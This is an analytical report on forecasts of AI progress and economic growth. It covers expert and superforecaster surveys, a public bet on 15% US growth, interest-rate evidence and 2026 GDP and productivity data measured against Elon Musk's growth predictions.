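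The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon also looks slow. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. While the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every seven months, METR's original estimate, it would pass eight hours early in 2027. The panel could still be right about AGI, since METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

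### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others the same question about every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is decades later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, and its journal version compares both dates with those from 2022.

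| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts does not know why the difference is so large. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations think of particular jobs, such as surgeon, and of everything that could go wrong in them. "Every task" is more abstract, and a researcher may picture a list of benchmarks. If so, the later date could be more considered, but it is hard to believe that many researchers expect some job to remain unautomated for half a century after machines can do every task in it.

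Smaller changes in how a question is asked also affect forecasts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two ways of asking about the same event. Some respondents give the years by which they think it will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while others estimate its chance of happening within fixed numbers of years. The second method has tended to produce later dates.

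AI Impacts then has to turn each person's three answers into a full probability curve and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If three researchers give AGI a 5%, a 30% and a 95% chance of arriving by 2040, their average forecast is 43% but their median is 30%. Neither figure shows how much they disagree, and disagreement among real respondents is large. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their experts' forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

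AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. The forecasts therefore leave out wars, and perhaps also a deliberate slowdown of the kind Amodei now wants. They estimate when machines could do the work, and firms might take many more years to use them.

The Forecasting Research Institute once misdescribed a result for a similar reason. It reported that experts gave "rapid progress" by 2030 a 23% chance, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. Someone certain that 23% of panellists would choose it would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that all of them would. The institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

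Different definitions do not explain every gap, however. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would almost certainly meet the institute's definition of AGI, which excludes physical work and allows a higher cost. Yet the researchers expect the harder threshold to be met in 2042, while the panel's date for the easier one is 2050. The two groups must disagree about AI itself or have responded differently to the way the questions were asked.

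### What economists and forecasters expect for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best survey evidence on growth. It surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. In each group, the median respondent expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Typical forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The economy would double in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in 41 years at 1.7%.

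AI company employees gave about the same figure as everyone else. Amodei's 10% to 15% and Douglas's economic doublings may be common forecasts among the insiders who write about growth, but they don't seem typical of the industry's staff, or at least of those who answer surveys.

The economists arrived at 2.5% even though they gave, on average, a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

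Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to the economy in the rapid scenario. Economists' median forecast was growth of 3.5%, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. They expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. The rapid scenario goes beyond Amodei's powerful AI in some ways, since it includes robots. So even economists who assume he is right about the technology expect only about a quarter to a third of the growth he considers possible.

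Their reasons are much the same as Moll and Imas's, and include slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues calculate that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they differ on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. This is evidence against the explanation O'Neill and Cunningham favour, that economists forecast low growth because they don't expect AGI. If Karger and colleagues are right, experts could still disagree about growth after AGI arrived.

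The economists' forecasts varied much more for the rapid scenario than overall, so a minority could have expected double-digit growth even though the median was 3.5%. The choice of scenarios may also have influenced the answers. Even the slow scenario includes AI that can handle half of all day-long freelance software jobs, and there was no option for people who expected less.

Many experts expect AI to be as important as electricity but don't expect explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans). Level 8 is compatible with ordinary growth, since electricity spread during a century in which US output per person grew by about 2% a year.

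Other surveys leave the size of the effect open. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* asked leading economists whether they agreed that AI would "lead to a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person within ten years. An economist could agree whether they expected growth to rise by half a percentage point or by ten. Acemoglu replied that the applications needed for substantial growth did not exist yet, and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them.

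The Federal Reserve's September 2026 projections for growth in 2027 ranged from 2% to 2.9%, with a median of 2.4%, according to The News International. Even the highest was well below the roughly 4% that Musk guessed two days later. Central bankers don't sell AI, but they rarely forecast a sharp break with the recent past, and would probably be late to predict one. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3% to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession. Karger's economists expect growth close to that only in the rapid scenario.

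### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026 five people bet on whether, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person would rise by at least 15% within a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it would, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on the same side. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet that it would not, staking $40,000 and $200,000 respectively.

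The fast-growth side stands to win $240,000 and to lose $60,000. If p is the probability of fast growth, the bet is fair when

p × 240,000 = (1 − p) × 60,000,

which gives p = 20%. This does not mean that the bettors agree on 20%. Each side should think the odds favour it, so MacAskill's side presumably puts the chance above 20% and Moll's side below.

The fast-growth side wins if output per person in one quarter is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier. When growth is steady, this means growing at least 15% over the previous year. After a recession, the condition is harder to meet. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 within a year, that 15.6% growth would not count, because output per person would be only 4% above its old peak.

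The terms also cover other possible disputes. They specify the official data series and which estimate counts if the result is close. Later revisions can't reopen the bet, and the population count includes only human beings, even if statisticians someday count AI systems. The stakes are adjusted for inflation, but nobody has set the money aside, so payment depends on the losers' honour. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or other large risks.

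The threshold is high enough that Moll could win even if many of the technologists' forecasts came true. If output per person grew 14% a year for seven years, it would be 2.5 times as large, and the fast-growth side would still lose. Only the top of Amodei's range of 10% to 15% reaches the threshold. Anthropic's extreme scenario, with 16.6% growth in its last year, would probably just exceed it after allowing for population growth.

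The implied 20% also understates how confident someone should be before taking the fast-growth side. An extra dollar is worth less to richer people, and this side wins only in a future where most people are probably much richer. Suppose a bettor expects to be twice as rich in that future, so an extra dollar would be worth half as much to them. A prize of $100,000 would then be worth about $50,000 today, and staking $25,000 would make sense only if the chance of winning were above one in three.

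More people may have joined the bet by November. EconoTimes, reporting a roundup by the economist Arnold Kling, gives Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000 and adds the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson on the other. The August document names neither Patel nor Hanson. Moll's doubled stake would fit a second $10,000 bet on the same terms, perhaps with Patel. Betting against fast growth would be consistent with Hanson's historical work, in which he suggests that a far faster mode of growth is possible but doesn't predict it before 2034.

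In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok called the two sides' disagreement real and important and said he would side with Moll. Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky had made an earlier bet on world growth, also at uneven odds. A commenter on Caplan's newsletter, Bet On It, put Karnofsky's chance of winning at about 10%. These bets show what a few confident people sincerely believe, but five or ten bettors are too few to make a market. The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet is no substitute, because it could be won with only slightly faster productivity growth.

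### What interest rates imply

Bond prices reflect the decisions of far more people, with far more money at stake. If investors expected explosive growth, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and firms would also want to borrow more to build the machines. Lenders could then demand a higher rate.

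Economists express the part about saving with a consumption equation:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption per person and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year. The exponent γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, someone who consumes 10% more next year values an extra dollar then at 1/1.1 of its value now. With ρ at 1%, that person will save only if each dollar saved returns at least 1.01 × 1.1, or 1.111. The real interest rate is therefore 11.1%, compared with 3.0% if consumption grows by 2%. If γ is 2, the two rates are 22.2% and 5.1%.

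Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They compared countries and found that long-term real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. They also argued that a high risk of extinction should raise rates, because people who don't expect to be alive have no reason to save. Long-term US real rates were below 2% when they first made the argument in early 2023, so they concluded that investors expected neither explosive growth nor catastrophe from AI in the next few decades.

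In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked instead at how US bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Under the consumption equation, this implies that investors either lowered their growth expectations or came to consider extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. One would expect yields to rise if each new model had convinced investors that AGI was near. But there were only a few releases, and other news also moves bond yields over several weeks. A good model could also lower expectations if investors had hoped for a better one.

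Economists differ on how much weight the argument deserves. When Halperin discussed it on an Empiricrafting podcast, one host had already found it convincing and the other had not. One problem is that bond investors may never have thought seriously about AGI, or may consider it too speculative to act on. An investor who disagrees could borrow at today's low rates, but would have to pay interest for years before being proved right.

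Another problem is that the equation treats everyone as one average consumer. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, for example, nearly all the gains go to the owners of capital. Workers who expected that future might save more in case they lost their jobs, which would push interest rates down. The argument works best if the gains from AI are shared widely or if the people who will receive them do most of the saving.

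Interest rates also provide little information about outcomes that investors consider possible but unlikely. Suppose consumption will grow either by 2% a year for 30 years, or by 2% a year for 10 years and then 10% a year for 20. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and continuous compounding, the real rate on a 30-year bond depends on the chance of the second path as follows.

| Chance of fast growth | 30-year real interest rate |
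|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, because a bond pays the same whether or not the growth happens, and investors value it mainly in case they don't become rich. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but they don't rule out the odds in Moll's bet.

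The same calculation shows why the rise in bond yields in 2026 is hard to interpret. A rise of half a point could mean that investors had begun to give explosive growth a substantial chance, but there are more common explanations. Higher inflation raises ordinary bond yields without changing real rates. Heavy government borrowing and tighter monetary policy can also raise real rates, and the brokerage Dolat Capital, quoted in The News International, described a "more hawkish central-bank stance" that September. AI companies were also borrowing to build data centres, which would raise rates by adding to current demand for money, even if the data centres never led to faster growth.

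Comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds of different maturities could help separate these causes. Monetary policy mostly affects rates over the next few years, whereas expectations of explosive growth in the 2030s should mainly raise the real rates investors expect for that decade. Government debt could raise those rates too, so this comparison would not isolate the effect of AI.

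## What output and productivity data show so far

US output was 2.3% larger in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, close to its usual growth rate. Growth within the third quarter was much faster, at an annualised 4.3%, partly because companies were spending heavily on AI data centres. Productivity has also grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but little of that improvement can have come from people using AI yet.

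### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%. On 25 November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised this to 4.3%, almost double the second quarter's 2.2%. BEA normally publishes three estimates for each quarter. Economists polled by Reuters had expected 3.5%, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). BEA's income-based measure of the economy grew by 4.4%, so the acceleration is probably not an error in one set of data.

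| Quarter | Earlier estimate (annualised) | Latest estimate (annualised) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −0.6% | 0.1% |
| Q2 2025 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.4% | 3.4% to 4.3% |
| Q4 2025 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The latest figures for 2025 come from a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The range for the third quarter of 2025 is an inference. In October, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) called 3.4% the fastest growth in a year, so the rate a year earlier should be at least 3.4%. It should also be below 4.3%, because that was the fastest rate since 2023.

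To find growth over the last four quarters, one multiplies the four annualised rates together and takes the fourth root:

(1.002 × 1.025 × 1.022 × 1.043)^(1/4) − 1 = 2.3%.

Output rose by about 1.1% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after much slower growth in each of the previous three quarters. It would have to grow at an annualised 7.1% in the fourth quarter for the economy to be 4% larger at the end of 2026 than at the start. If that rate is 2% instead, the economy will end the year 2.7% larger.

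Growth also slowed sharply after a strong quarter in 2025. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) put third-quarter growth at 4.4%, but BEA then reported 0.5% for the fourth quarter, and the economy grew by only about 2% over the year. The fourth quarter of 2026 may also be slower than the third, since Brown reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October.

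Even 4.3% growth would not have been remarkable in earlier decades. The economist James Hamilton puts average growth since 1947 at 3.1% in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), though the workforce grew faster for much of that time than it does now.

### What the growth consisted of

The table breaks growth down by type of spending, in percentage points. The third-quarter figures come from Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026) and add up to BEA's total. The second-quarter figures come from Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*, except for imports, which are calculated by subtracting the other components from total growth.

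| Contribution to growth | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Investment in buildings, equipment and software | 0.8 with inventories | 2.1 |
| Change in inventories | Included above | 1.6 |
| Government | Slightly negative | 1.0 |
| Exports | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Imports | About −1.5 | −2.6 |
| Total | 2.2 | 4.3 |

Business investment grew at an annualised 16.1% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and contributed about 2.2 percentage points to GDP growth, while housing investment fell. AI was a large part of the boom in business investment. In BEA's first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4% and software spending at 9.6%, according to Rainey. The November revision raised the software figure further.

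But much of the equipment came from abroad. According to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), the graphics processors and memory chips in data centres come largely from Asia, and manufacturers assemble many of the servers there or in Mexico. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $70 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so US GDP rises by $30 million.

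Commentators have both overstated and understated investment's contribution to growth. Freedom Bunker credits investment, including inventories, with 87% of third-quarter growth, using a method that ignores imports. By the same method, consumer spending accounts for another 65%, bringing the total to more than 150%. Zahn suggests in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated* that imported chips pushed GDP down, but buying them leaves GDP unchanged because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports.

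Nobody can calculate AI's net contribution from these figures, because they don't show which imports were for data centres. Building AI would have added almost nothing to GDP if the whole increase in imports was AI equipment, but could have added up to about 2 points if none of it was. Hamilton, writing about the first estimate, calls the net contribution "more modest" than the investment boom suggests, which seems right.

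He attributes most of the change from the second quarter to inventories, the goods that firms have produced or bought but not yet sold. Their contribution is unlikely to last, because inventories add to growth only when firms stock up faster than in the previous quarter. The largest increases were in wholesale trade and manufacturing, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Some of these goods may have been imported, in which case they also add nothing to GDP.

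Consumer spending contributed more to growth than any other single category in both the second and third quarters. Richer households, whose shares had risen in value, drove most of it, according to The Standard. AI may therefore also have contributed to growth by making shareholders feel wealthier. Such growth depends on what investors expect from AI and could reverse if they change their minds, and technology shares did fall sharply in November.

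### Building AI and using it

Building data centres raises growth only while spending on them is increasing. If companies spend 1% of GDP on American-made data centres one year and 2% the next, the increase adds about one percentage point to growth in the second year. Spending 2% again in the third year adds nothing, and going back to 1% subtracts a point. Once built, the data centres raise output only if people do something valuable with them.

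The forecasts of double-digit growth depend mainly on people using AI, which should raise output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that productivity in US businesses outside farming grew at an annualised 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose 3.7% and hours only 0.1%. BLS published this estimate before the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised GDP upwards, so the next one will probably be higher.

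Over four quarters the gain was smaller, at 2.1%, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns that quarterly productivity figures often swing widely. BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2025, Preliminary* (2026) put growth in that quarter at 4.9%, later revised to 5.2%, but growth didn't stay near that rate in the following quarters.

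The longer trend is more encouraging. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Some of the improvement comes from better data on hours. BLS left its estimate of output unchanged but raised its estimate of productivity growth for the current period from 2.0% to 2.2% after finding that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought.

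Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year so far during Erik Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon, so Brynjolfsson is well placed to win. Growth of only about 1.0% a year from now until the end of 2029 would keep the average at the 1.8% he needs.

AI can explain only a small part of the faster trend. Growing at 2.2% instead of 1.5% since the end of 2019 has made output per hour about 4.7% higher than it would otherwise be. Anthropic's economists estimate that AI was doing 1.4% of work tasks in mid-2026, with a productivity gain of 35% to 57% on each. Their multiplication then gives a rise in total factor productivity of

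0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30 to 0.45 = 0.3% to 0.4%.

That estimate rests partly on judgement, and the true share of tasks could be two or three times as large. Even then, something else would have to explain most of the improvement, some of which came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the productivity release, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is the kind of change economists expect from automation, and William Nordhaus lists a rising capital share among the signs of an approaching growth explosion. But labour's share was falling long before generative AI, so a record low is weak evidence unless the decline also speeds up.

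Data by industry may show firms buying AI before they have learned to profit from it. In the second quarter, the gross output of private service industries, which includes what they buy from other firms, grew at an annualised 6.0%. Their value added, which excludes those purchases, grew at only 2.5%, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Service firms were using more inputs for each unit of value they added. Those inputs could include computing and AI subscriptions, as well as many other things.

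### Programmers and companies

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers, so its effects should appear early in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A programmer could therefore correctly report a large productivity gain even though users see little difference.

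The gap between code and releases is about what one would expect if the rest of the work had not sped up. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it. Suppose writing code accounts for 36% of the work behind a release, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of the work is 0.5. If programmers then produce 2.8 times as much code, releases rise by 30%. The 36% is illustrative but not implausible. There was a similar gap at Anthropic between how productive staff felt and how fast the company progressed.

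The result for downloads is harder to interpret. People have limited time to try new apps, so more releases may compete for the same users. Downloads also miss improvements to existing apps and software that companies write for their own use. The study is good evidence that lines of code are a poor measure of economic value, but it doesn't show that the extra code was worthless.

Company surveys show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Because that share counts effects of any size, the effect could have grown at firms that had already reported one.

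Profits can also stay flat when productivity rises. If accounting firms all use AI to halve the cost of preparing a tax return, competition may force them to lower their prices. Customers gain, and real output can increase, but the firms earn no more than before.

### Why the gains may not appear in GDP

The simplest explanation is that AI's effects take time to appear. Most US firms were not yet using AI in late 2025, and Brynjolfsson argues that those that adopt it must first reorganize. The hours they spend reorganizing count as labour, but what they learn does not count as output, so measured productivity can fall at first.

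Bottlenecks could hold the gains down for longer than slow adoption, because they could persist even after all firms had adopted AI. For example, a building project may still have to wait for a permit after the architect has finished the drawings.

Some gains do not appear in GDP. If someone writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, GDP falls by $500, although the person may be just as well served. Statisticians value the software that companies write for themselves mainly by what it cost to make. If a programmer produces twice as much useful software for the same salary, measured investment therefore rises little unless statisticians also record a fall in the software's price.

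A lower estimate of inflation accounted for a third of BEA's 0.9-point upward revision to third-quarter growth, as Freedom Bunker points out. BEA's estimate of growth in current dollars rose by only 0.6 points. The new data included a price index for software publishing. Agencies routinely update their price data, though Freedom Bunker calls this addition "convenient". The higher growth figure is more accurate if software really became cheaper or better, but too high if the index overstates the improvement.

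Measurement problems are unlikely to be hiding growth of 10%. Recorded growth is 2.3%, so statisticians would have to be missing more than $2 trillion of output in a single year, and even more the next year if growth continued at that rate. A gap that large should show up in other data, such as wages, tax receipts or the number of people who could afford to stop working.

Other events could more easily have offset an ordinary boost from AI. The Iran war began in late February and pushed up energy prices, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Without AI, growth might have been well below 2.3%, but economists can't observe that alternative. This is one reason studies of particular firms and occupations are useful even when national figures look normal.

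### Musk's growth forecasts so far

In December 2025 Musk forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, or between 24 December 2026 and 24 June 2027. At the start of December 2026 that period had not begun, so his forecast had not yet been proved wrong. But inflation-adjusted growth had not reached 5% in any quarter since his post. Even before adjusting for inflation, growth in the third quarter was only 6.2%.

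The table gives the growth required if he meant a single quarter and if he meant a full year. The second quarter of 2027 ends six days after his deadline, but including it seems fair.

| Reading | Growth needed | First estimate due |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter at an annualised 10% | 2.4% within the quarter | Late April or late July 2027 |
| 10% over the year to Q1 2027 | An annualised 17.2% in each of the next two quarters | Late April 2027 |
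| 10% over the year to Q2 2027 | An annualised 12.0% in each of the next three quarters | Late July 2027 |

Even the reading of the forecast that is easiest to meet requires output to grow more than twice as fast as it did in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly growth has not reached an annualised 10% since 1978, except in the 2020 rebound from the first pandemic lockdowns. If AI investment had to supply all the extra growth, business investment would need to contribute about 7.9 percentage points instead of 2.2, and imports could not subtract more from growth than they already do. The forecast will therefore almost certainly be wrong unless there is an extraordinary change within months.

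BEA's revisions probably won't change that conclusion. They raised estimated growth by 0.7 percentage points for the second quarter of 2026 and by 0.9 for the third, and revisions of that size would matter only if estimated growth were close to 10%. BEA plans to publish its third estimate for the second quarter of 2027 on 30 September, which would be a sensible date to settle the forecast.

Musk's guess of about 4% growth in 2027 is much more plausible, though still well above the Federal Reserve's median projection. Annual growth is usually measured by comparing average output in a calendar year with average output in the year before. If the economy grows at an annualised 2% in the last quarter of 2026, it will have to grow at an annualised rate of about 4.7% in every quarter of 2027 to reach 4% on that measure. To reach 3.3%, the threshold in his later post, it would have to grow at about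 3.6% in every quarter. The economy exceeded that rate in the third quarter of 2026, but not in any of the previous three quarters.

In the later post, Musk also predicted that growth would be more than 50% higher than in 2026, which has become harder to achieve. If the economy grows 2% in the fourth quarter, growth for 2026 as a whole would be about 2.5%, so growth in 2027 would have to exceed about 3.7%. Growth of 3.5% would make Musk right about the number he gave but wrong about the comparison he based it on. BEA should publish its first estimate for 2027 in early 2028.
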